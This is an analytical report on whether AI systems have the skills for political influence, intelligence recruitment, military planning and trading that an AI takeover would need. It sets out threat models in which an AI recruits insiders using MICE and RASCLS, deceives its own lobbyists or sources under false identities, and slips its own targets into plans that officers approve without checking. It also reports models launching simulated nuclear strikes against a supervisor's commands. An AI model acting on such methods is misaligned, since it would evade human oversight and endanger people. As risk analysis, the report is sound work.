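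The case is also weak evidence of how well AI writes. If the comments influenced the board, it was because of their number, since a board might assume that 20,000 comments came from 20,000 people who cared. If those people existed and agreed with the message, the AI only saved them the work of writing. Otherwise the campaign was faking public support, which environmental and health groups want officials to investigate. This tactic will probably work less well as more people use it, since agencies can verify identities or stop paying attention to volume.

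Kreps and Kriner (2023) emailed thousands of US state legislators, using some messages written by people and others written by GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. The legislators answered the AI-written messages almost as often as the human-written ones. Their replies don't show that the messages changed any votes, but they do show that a single AI-written letter could get an office's attention at a time when few legislators would have suspected a machine wrote it.

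Much of a lobbyist's drafting is more specialized than this. Legislators' staff are often short of time, and a lobbyist who gives them a summary of the evidence and a ready-made amendment saves them work while shaping the bill. AI could clearly produce such documents, but staff are more likely to use them if they trust the sender, so access is still a problem.

### A consultant nobody will meet

Suppose an AI writes better speeches, memos and campaign plans than any consultant, but no politician, journalist or donor will meet it. A firm could give it all the desk work and keep a few partners to see clients and officials. By a task-share measure, the AI would be doing most of the job. The competence premise would hold for drafting and written persuasion but fail for access, which only the partners would have.

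A stricter measure might require the AI to replace the partners as well. An AI that met this measure would have access to officials, since no client would keep paying for a lobbyist whom officials ignored. But officials would first have to change how they behave, and a better model might not be enough to persuade them.

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that uses its skills in communication, long-term planning and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) to get its way. Musheno points out that being able to generate propaganda doesn't give an AI an audience that trusts it, and that an actor may also need to have a distribution network already.

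An AI might lobby through human employees. Politicians regularly meet lobbyists whose clients they have never met, so an AI with money could hire a firm, choose whom to approach and write the talking points. US law requires lobbying firms to name their clients, but the client could be an ordinary-looking company. The bigger weakness is that the contacts belong to the employees. Former Senate aides earn money from connections they made themselves, and they could take these to another client, refuse an assignment or talk to a reporter. An AI that hid its identity from its own lobbyists would face less of this risk, but keeping up that deception is closer to an intelligence officer's job than a consultant's.

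An AI seeking political influence looks more likely to succeed by working through users who already trust it, which requires no lobbyists. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He started the conversation himself, so the low reply rates that limit campaign texts didn't apply. About half of American adults use chatbots. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's view of the world, told NPR that a chatbot may reinforce someone's existing leaning, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

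ChatGPT told the man that it shouldn't try to tell him how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that some other chatbots have given users lists of candidates to vote for. It also describes a study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the tests. The errors showed no sign of manipulation, but an AI that deliberately gave voters such false information could affect who votes without changing anyone's mind.

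Some legislators and their staff presumably ask chatbots for advice. An aide who asks a chatbot to summarize a bill every morning is giving it the kind of regular access to a legislator's office that lobbyists charge a lot of money for. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues worry that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A model with aims of its own could do the same if its developer didn't notice.

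The developer, or someone else, might well notice a chatbot's political bias. Outsiders can ask it the same questions thousands of times and look for a pattern, and OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias. Individual users are much less likely to notice. In the experiments against debaters and canvassers, whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

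Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A single conversation had lost most of its effect within ten months, but someone who consults a chatbot every day will have had about 300 more conversations by then.

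## Intelligence analysis and the handling of human sources

People often confuse two jobs in an intelligence agency. An analyst works at a desk, using satellite images, intercepted messages, reports from human sources and public material to judge what an adversary can and intends to do. A case officer finds people with access to secrets, persuades them to hand the secrets over, and manages them for as long as they keep doing it. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett (2013) expects any officer in the CIA's clandestine service to describe the mission as "to recruit spies to steal secrets and conduct covert action".

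An AI seeking power would need an analyst's skills to work out who was likely to oppose it, what they had noticed and how they would respond. It would also need a case officer's skills to recruit people to act for it, such as an engineer who leaves an account open or an official who passes on a warning. Unlike mass persuasion, this may take only a handful of people, but they have to be the right ones, and they have to keep cooperating once doing so becomes dangerous.

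### Forecasting contests

Analysts both predict events and explain them. Researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but nobody has a good way to grade an explanation.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict data centers. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system, and beat four startups that had raised a combined total of over $15 million. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

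Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20.03 a year before that. On this logarithmic scale, if the bots gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a probability of 50%, a gap of 20 points means the professionals gave it about 61%, and a gap of 0.26 means they gave it about 50.1%. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

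Good results on another benchmark, ForecastBench, are harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. The comparison used human predictions last collected in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its own client work, though it calls that a small sample.

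Another criticism matters more for intelligence work. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well on these questions by repeating what a crowd already believed. No market has a price for what a secret adversary is planning. (In its own tournaments, Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them.)

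### How accurate human analysts are

The best data on real intelligence forecasts are older. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from the reports of one strategic intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put numbers on their judgments, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts established what had happened, and the researchers calculated a Brier score:

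Brier score = Σ(f − o)² ÷ N

Here f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events as the forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts scored 0.074. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting.

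The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. A simple formula that pushed their probabilities toward 0 or 1 reduced their average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. An AI could apply such a correction automatically.

The published numbers can't show whether the bots are now better than these analysts, because the questions, scoring rules and time limits were all different, and the analysts chose many of the events they forecast. They might have chosen easy ones, although *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 3,622 forecasts, found no support for that explanation. The analysts could also use secret material, and neither study separates the value of that material from their skill in interpreting it. Someone would need to know the difference to predict how well an AI analyst would do on its own.

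### AI-written intelligence

Agencies have started to let AI write assessments. In 2025 the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, said the agency was circulating AI-generated intelligence so routinely that it had created a standard label for such products. The label states that a product "has not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*.

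In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement. Ellis also said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade, according to Semafor and Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He promised that the coworkers wouldn't do analysts' thinking for them, but he also said they would help draft a report's key judgments, or main conclusions, which is hard to do without some of that thinking.

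These announcements are evidence that agencies are willing to use AI this way, but not that the reports are accurate. Outsiders can't check their accuracy, and the agencies may not know it either. Mandel and Barnes point out that intelligence organizations seldom track the accuracy of their own forecasts, partly because many analysts resist giving numbers. Without numbers, someone has to decide what "a serious possibility" meant before the forecast can be scored. Researchers once had readers estimate the probabilities that written reports implied, to compare the reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* argues that the readers' estimates were strongly correlated with the readers' own opinions, so the estimates may not have been a reliable measure of the reports.

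Continued employment is weaker evidence of competence in intelligence analysis than in penetration testing. Unlike a penetration tester's client, an agency could employ an AI analyst for years because it wrote clearly and met its deadlines, without finding out whether its judgments were any good.

### Judging an opponent who hides

Even an AI as good as the best analysts would have learned the job with its employer's satellites, intercepts and human sources, and it would lose access to them if it acted alone. Its employer might credit the AI's skill for results that depended heavily on the intelligence it was given.

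Forecasting contests avoid this problem because their questions rest mainly on public information, but they generally don't test how well forecasters handle deception. Oil traders aren't trying to mislead the people who forecast oil prices on Metaculus, whereas an adversary hides its plans, plants false clues, and may change course if it learns that someone has predicted its next move. Contest organizers also supply the questions, but an analyst has to work out what to ask. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from a US think tank on technology and national security, says one benefit of human sources is that they can point out things analysts didn't know to ask about.

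An AI planning against opponents would also need conditional forecasts, such as how a government would react if it learned that a model had copied itself, and how that reaction would change if the news came from a journalist instead of the developer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters. They are preparing a new test, which may show a smaller gap.

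Much intelligence analysis now rests on open sources, which an AI can read without an employer's help. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An AI with enough computers could come close to doing the work of a separate analyst for every manager at every data center, which no agency could staff.

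An AI's opponents might also be unusually easy to study. AI companies publish safety policies and descriptions of their tests, legislators debate in public, and many of the people involved use AI models at work. A model that reads an engineer's email to draft replies has access that foreign intelligence services rarely get, though this is only useful if the model can keep what it learns or pass it on.

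Open sources don't reliably reveal intent. SCSP argues that only human sources can, since leaders discuss their most sensitive plans face to face and away from any device. The report draws on workshops that included former practitioners of human intelligence, who might be expected to favor this view. But the argument fits this case well, because a company that suspected its own model would have good reason to discuss the matter where the model couldn't listen. The model would then need someone present to tell it what was said.

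### Why people agree to spy

The standard account of why people become human sources lists four motives, abbreviated as MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Coercion usually means a threat to expose something, such as an affair or a debt. Ego covers the wish to feel important or to outwit one's superiors. Later versions add grievance. Oleg Penkovsky, for example, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, felt he had been denied a promotion he deserved.

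Burkett thought recruiters should also use what psychologists had learned about influence since the early 1980s. He proposed a second acronym, RASCLS, based on six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favor
- authority: they defer to someone who seems expert or official
- scarcity: they value an offer more if it may not last
- commitment and consistency: having agreed to something small, they find it harder to refuse something larger
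- liking: they say yes to people they like
- social proof: they do what they believe others like them are doing

MICE describes what might lead someone to spy, while RASCLS is closer to a method for persuading them to do it. A case officer might first ask for a published report, then for an opinion on it, and only months later for a secret document.

Most ways of motivating a source don't obviously require a body. An AI could pay a source electronically if it had money, and an AI that could hack might find material for blackmail. An AI could also flatter someone, listen to their complaints at any hour, and do them favors such as rewriting a job application or explaining a medical result. Appealing to ideology might be easier for an AI than for a foreign government, since some people may sincerely believe that AI systems deserve more power or freedom.

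### Recruiting at a distance

MacDonald, summarizing Burkett, lists six stages in a source's career. The last column of the table is mostly inference, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI tried to recruit someone who held real secrets.

| Stage | What the case officer does | What an AI could do by text or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Finds people who could supply what the agency needs | Nearly all of it, from public and commercial data |
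| Assessing | Judges their access, motives and weaknesses | Much of it, though an online profile may be misleading or bait |
| Developing | Builds a relationship and tests their willingness | Long conversations, but no meetings |
| Recruiting | Asks them to spy | The pitch itself |
| Handling | Trains them, sets tasks and collects what they learn | Instructions and debriefing, but no exchange of equipment |
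| Handing over or ending | Passes them to a colleague or breaks off contact | A smooth handover to another copy with complete notes |

SCSP is optimistic that in the early stages an AI could hold hundreds of developing conversations at once, each with a convincing persona. It expects machines to help at every stage while people keep the final decisions. But it contradicts itself about trust. Its summary says AI will build "rapport and trust" with targets through long, tailored conversations, while a later passage says an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to make someone betray their country. The later passage cites Richard Moore, then head of Britain's MI6, who called the bond between officer and source "uniquely stubbornly human". Experienced officers' views on this are worth considering, but Moore's remark isn't a test of what AI can do.

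Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* gives an example of such a bond. A source in a country that banned religion confided to Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, that he was deeply religious, and the two prayed together. An AI could talk about faith with such a man every night, but it is unclear whether he would risk prison for an AI. The campaign chatbots and petition experiments showed that people will confide in an AI and do small things it asks, but none of those people had much to lose.

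Remote first contact has a precedent. The CIA has released online videos inviting disillusioned Russians to get in touch, and RUSI's *Poking the Bear* reports that the campaigns of 2022 and 2023 drew more than 2.1 million views. The CIA called the campaigns extremely successful, but view counts don't show how many viewers became sources. The Russians who watched also knew that a powerful government was making the offer.

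Case officers rely on that backing much as analysts rely on secret collection. An agency can offer a source money for life, a new passport and a home abroad, and sources have some reason to believe the promise because the agency wants to recruit others. An AI on its own could promise the same things but might be unable to deliver them. It could get around this by posing as an agency, a company or a journalist. Case officers have long recruited under false flags, letting a source believe he is helping a different country. An AI may find it easier than a human to keep up a false identity in writing, but the deception gets harder when the source asks to meet.

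Scale is less of an advantage in recruiting sources than in advertising. Suppose an AI approaches 500 people, of whom 1% become sources and 5% report the approach to their employer or the police. It gains five sources and gives its opponents 25 warnings. These numbers are invented, but a refusal harms a case officer far more than an unanswered text harms a political campaign. Careful selection would improve the odds, as would keeping conversations innocent until the target shows some interest.

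According to SCSP, surveillance through phone records, card payments and facial recognition makes it hard for a case officer to travel under a false name. An AI can't be identified by its face or arrested at a meeting. But all its contact with a source would go through phones and computers, which investigators can search, and police can still arrest the source.

An AI might need only one good human recruit to handle the physical part of the job. Agencies sometimes use a trusted source to recruit and run others, and an AI could do the same by having its recruit meet the people it had found and groomed online. That recruit would also know enough to expose the whole operation.

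## Military staff planning

Intelligence analysts estimate what an opponent will do, and military staff officers plan what to do about it. Suppose a general wants to keep a port open until Friday. The officers draw up several courses of action, such as holding a line outside the city, defending the docks, or destroying the bridges the enemy needs. They estimate the casualties, fuel and time each would involve, and look for ways it could fail. The general chooses one, and the officers write orders that give every unit a job, place and time.

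Staff officers plan operations, but as staff they have neither command (the authority to give orders that others must obey) nor force (the units that carry out those orders). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Col. John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's battle management project, on officers who can't order a cyber operation but must still "package the options for the general". They still influence the decision, because a general mostly chooses among the options the staff has prepared.

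An AI would need planning skill for any takeover that people resisted. Task-share measures can't show whether an AI has that skill because they rely on labor data that leave out military jobs. The best evidence therefore comes from the armed forces' own experiments.

### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI planners with its own people in a series of experiments called DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for simulated battle problems. A later experiment, MASH, combined several such tools.

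| Experiment | Speed | Quality of the AI's plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | AI about seven times as fast as people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, 2025 | AI: 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds; people: 3 in about 16 minutes | Officials' accounts differ |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | AI: under a minute; people: about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable; people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | One officer's estimate: five or six jobs in the time one used to take | No figures given |

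After DASH-2, a general on the project said some of the machine's plans wouldn't have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. But the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, since the human plans may have had faults too. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute each, an officer would need five hours to read the options for one problem, so most of the speed is useless unless the AI also decides which options to show.

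*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes DASH-3, in which seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems that included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled ship. The Air Force both ran the project and judged whether each plan was "viable and tactically valid".

Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the comparison favored the machines in several ways. The organizers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages to read beforehand, and people forgot things that the software retained. But the winning tool's developers had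 first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form it could use, which is a good part of a staff's work. The comparison also sets the best of seven tools, at 97%, against the human plans as a whole, at 48%.

DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that AI, given clean data, can produce workable tactical options faster than people under time pressure, but weak evidence about the rest of the job. The Air Force treats generating courses of action as one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can execute. Ohlund said in January 2026 that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

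Even with a 97% success rate per plan, an AI working alone that made 20 plans during a long operation would have a 46% chance of producing at least one unworkable plan, assuming failures were independent. An army can usually recover from one bad plan, but an AI hiding from its developer might not survive one.

MASH linked three of the steps. One tool worked out what could be done about a target, another ranked the available weapons or other means, and a third built courses of action around them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early trends showed much faster decisions but the analysis wasn't finished. He says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, on the latest DASH experiment, that the series is moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are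 closer to war, in which an enemy tries to disrupt the plan.

### Thunderforge and Maven

Planning a campaign involves many such problems over weeks or months. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype for this kind of planning in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge was meant to automate staff processes, help draft plans and play out alternative courses of action in AI wargames. These goals were stated before there was anything to test.

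*IFPV* (2026) describes common faults in plans that a language model writes in one step, including poor coordination and actions that units couldn't carry out. A layered team of AI agents that checked hard constraints before acting improved mission success by 19.4% and cut average operational cost by 41.7%. Some of the weakness therefore seems to come from how people use the models, which can be fixed without better models.

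Commanders already use Palantir's Maven Smart System in war to help them find and choose targets. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and other data. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that Maven, running on Anthropic's Claude, produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day of the US war with Iran in February 2026, and that people still gave the order to fire. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited it with helping the military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

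Maven also needs far fewer people. Before the war, an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

These reports establish that AI now does staff work in real operations, on a large scale and at great speed, but not that it chooses targets well. A count of targets hit doesn't show whether they were the right ones or whether hitting them advanced the war's aims. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That investigation, also published as *Maven's dawn*, concerns early use in Somalia, so it provides little evidence about the current system. The rise in deaths also doesn't by itself show that the AI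 caused it.

### Language models in crisis wargames

Maven helps choose targets after someone else has decided to fight. Researchers have tested how language models handle the decision whether to fight by having them play or advise national leaders in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The higher levels include threats of all-out attack as well as attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender.

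*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite result. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 64% figure for GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were in a long contest that one side had to win.

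Other results also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear level in 17% of Payne's open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65% of ordinary games ended in war, compared with 42.5% when the players could communicate and 100% when they knew which round would be the last. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis over Greenland and found that describing the situation in terms of coercion raised the escalation rate from 10.7% to 28.6%.

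The models are also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on crisis questions all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A staff officer whose advice changed that often would be hard to rely on. However, the study didn't include human answers, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. An older US–China wargame did include national security experts, and the models' responses could be more aggressive than theirs.

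Most of this research measures what models are inclined to do, not how well they plan. The models did show some skill in Payne's games. In one, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then struck on the last turn. But their opponents were other models, so the results don't show how they would do against a good human strategist.

The games also put every order into effect at once, which never happens with a real staff. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations from 2025 in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. A real staff officer would need other people's cooperation to do that.

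### Cheap prediction and human judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that AI will make people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, it divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means interpreting the data, and judgment means working out which action best fits one's goals and values. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the data and judgment it depends on, just as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. Good data and clear judgment are both often lacking in war.

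In the port example, an AI might predict that holding the outer line will save the docks but lead to 200 more deaths. More data won't settle whether saving the docks is worth those deaths, because that is a value judgment.

The argument is sound, but it applies better to a system that only predicts than to one that recommends. A planning tool that ranks courses of action by risk, fuel and time relies on weights for how much each factor matters. Commanders use their judgment when they set those weights themselves, but if they accept the tool's defaults, they may not notice that choosing the weights required judgment.

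A more practical objection is that people may not use their judgment, however valuable it is. Staff who accept nearly everything a machine recommends have in effect let it decide, even if the decision is formally theirs. This is more likely when they have many recommendations to review. One person reviewing 1,000 strike options in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, though ten people sharing the work would have over 14 minutes.

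Kahn and colleagues tested a small version of this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right.

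That result is reassuring about officers who can check the advice. The cadets could check it by comparing the aircraft with a guide, and the researchers excluded from this analysis the harder rounds in which they had hidden a key feature. Checking a campaign plan with hundreds of assumptions is more like those harder rounds. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues also found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid. An AI planner that is right 97% of the time could therefore make its users less watchful than one that is right 70% of the time.

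Officers may approve nearly every plan because the plans are good, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they have stopped using their judgment. Commanders can also exercise judgment beforehand. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, said officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected a level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. A headquarters could test how well its officers check plans by putting deliberately bad ones among the real ones and counting how many the officers catch.

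### Plans without forces, and approval without checking

An AI could plan campaigns better than any human staff and still have no authority or units. If it planned the capture of a port, it could carry out only the parts that require just a computer, such as disabling the harbor's systems, though it could pay people to do small jobs. It could also offer the plan to someone with an army, but that person would then decide what to do with it.

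Even a mediocre AI planner could influence what military units do if officers at a headquarters approved nearly everything it proposed and had no independent way to check it. The AI could leave out an option, exaggerate a risk, or add one target of its own to a list of a thousand. Units would follow the resulting orders because an officer with authority had signed them. An officer might look the target up on a map, but that would prove little if the same system had supplied the map.

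A mediocre AI planner with some use of command and force is closer to power than a brilliant one with neither. The brilliant planner couldn't get them by planning even better. The mediocre one got them because other people trusted it and were short of time, so a test of planning skill would wrongly rank the brilliant planner as closer to power.

The AI's power is limited because each plan has to look like a sensible response to the commander's request. It could divert a convoy far more easily than send troops to seize a parliament. Soldiers might also refuse an order that looked wrong. The officers could stop approving the AI's plans at any time, but if they can't check them, they may see no reason to stop until one visibly fails.

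Human staffs could abuse their position in the same way, and generals have always relied on work they couldn't check in detail. But in a targeting cell of 2,000 people, many might notice a strange target and ask about it. Maven has let 20 people do the work of a cell that size. A headquarters could use more copies of the AI to check the plans, but copies of the same model might share the fault or aim they were supposed to catch.

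## Trading, fundraising and starting companies

With money, an AI can hire people, rent computers and buy equipment even if it has no authority over anyone. Trading, fundraising and starting companies are lawful ways to get that money. Traders try to buy and sell at better prices than other people get, fundraisers persuade people to give or invest, and founders build a business that sells something. All three require more than skill. A trader needs prices that other traders haven't yet corrected, a fundraiser needs investors to trust whoever receives the money, and a founder needs customers and a company that someone legally owns.

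### Trading with real money

AI forecasters have caught up with professionals on Metaculus, but they wouldn't necessarily make money as traders. A trader profits only from information or judgment that the market price doesn't already reflect.

The startup Nof1 runs the best-known public trial, Alpha Arena. In its first round, in late 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency using market data but no news. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and GPT-5 lost 63%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*. Nof1 warned that these results might be luck. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six lost money. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a later round that used US technology stocks. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do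 in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two much larger groups of agents that users had set up. The agents in DX Terminal Pro traded novelty cryptocurrencies, while those in DXAP mostly made simulated trades at live prices.

| Trial | Starting money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round (2025) | $10,000 for each of 6 models | Just over two weeks | 2 of 6 models in profit |
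| Alpha Arena, later round | $10,000 for each of 8 models in each of 4 contests | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of the money lost |
| DX Terminal Pro (February–March 2026) | 4,984 ether, spread over 3,505 agents | 21 days | 16.2% of agents in profit |
| DXAP (June–August 2026) | Mostly $10,000 of simulated money per agent | 69 days | In one week in August, 15% of agents in profit, against 53% of comparable human traders |

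In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models betting real money on events lost an average of 22.6% in four weeks on the prediction market Kalshi. They lost only 1.1% on its rival Polymarket, where they could bet on any market.

Some of these trials made it hard to profit. DX Terminal Pro charged 2.3% on every swap, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% before an agent that bought and resold it broke even. But the agents in DXAP would have been down $148,000 by late July even without fees. Their bigger problem was managing their positions. They borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. About 43% of their positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day, yet nearly half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically selling after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 0.39 percentage points per position, which still wouldn't have made the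 agents profitable.

Most of these agents ran on Qwen models, and it is unclear whether better models would have done better. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models and found no measurable difference in decision quality, although Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much as the cheaper Qwen model. Stronger models have come out since.

Two weeks of profit is weak evidence of trading skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gave six models a simulated $100,000 and ran them 91 times through three periods of US stock market history, showing them each headline only after its publication time. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run had a significant alpha, meaning a return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would have produced.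 The agents followed rules reliably, so they could help someone who already had a profitable strategy.

The best counterexample is hedge fund company Bridgewater's AIA Macro fund, which uses AI to make investment decisions. Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* reports that the fund gained 16.4% in roughly the first nine months of 2026, when the S&P 500 index of US shares gained 11.5%. It has returned 13.2% a year since its launch in late 2023. Bridgewater has an 80-person team working on AI investing, so the fund's record doesn't show what the AI would earn alone.

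Even at a 13.2% annual return, $10,000 would earn only about $110 a month. To earn $100,000 a month at that rate, an AI would need about $9 million, which it would first have to get some other way.

### How competition reduces trading gains

When a trader buys an underpriced share, the purchase pushes the price up and leaves less profit for the next buyer. If thousands of traders use the same model to read the same news, most of them will trade too late to profit.

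Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, found a pattern consistent with this. They had ChatGPT judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company, then simulated buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. They measured the results with the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's gains with how much they fluctuate:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of returns

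The strategy's ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence, because much besides AI use changed in those years. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes another news-based strategy whose ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 as language models spread through the industry.

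Hedge funds that use AI had an early lead over other funds, but the lead later shrank, according to a review by Zhu and Cai (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*. The AI funds' returns were less correlated with each other than other funds' returns were, which is evidence against the idea that the AI funds were all making the same trades. Zhu and Cai found no general AI method that has been publicly shown to earn lasting profits after costs.

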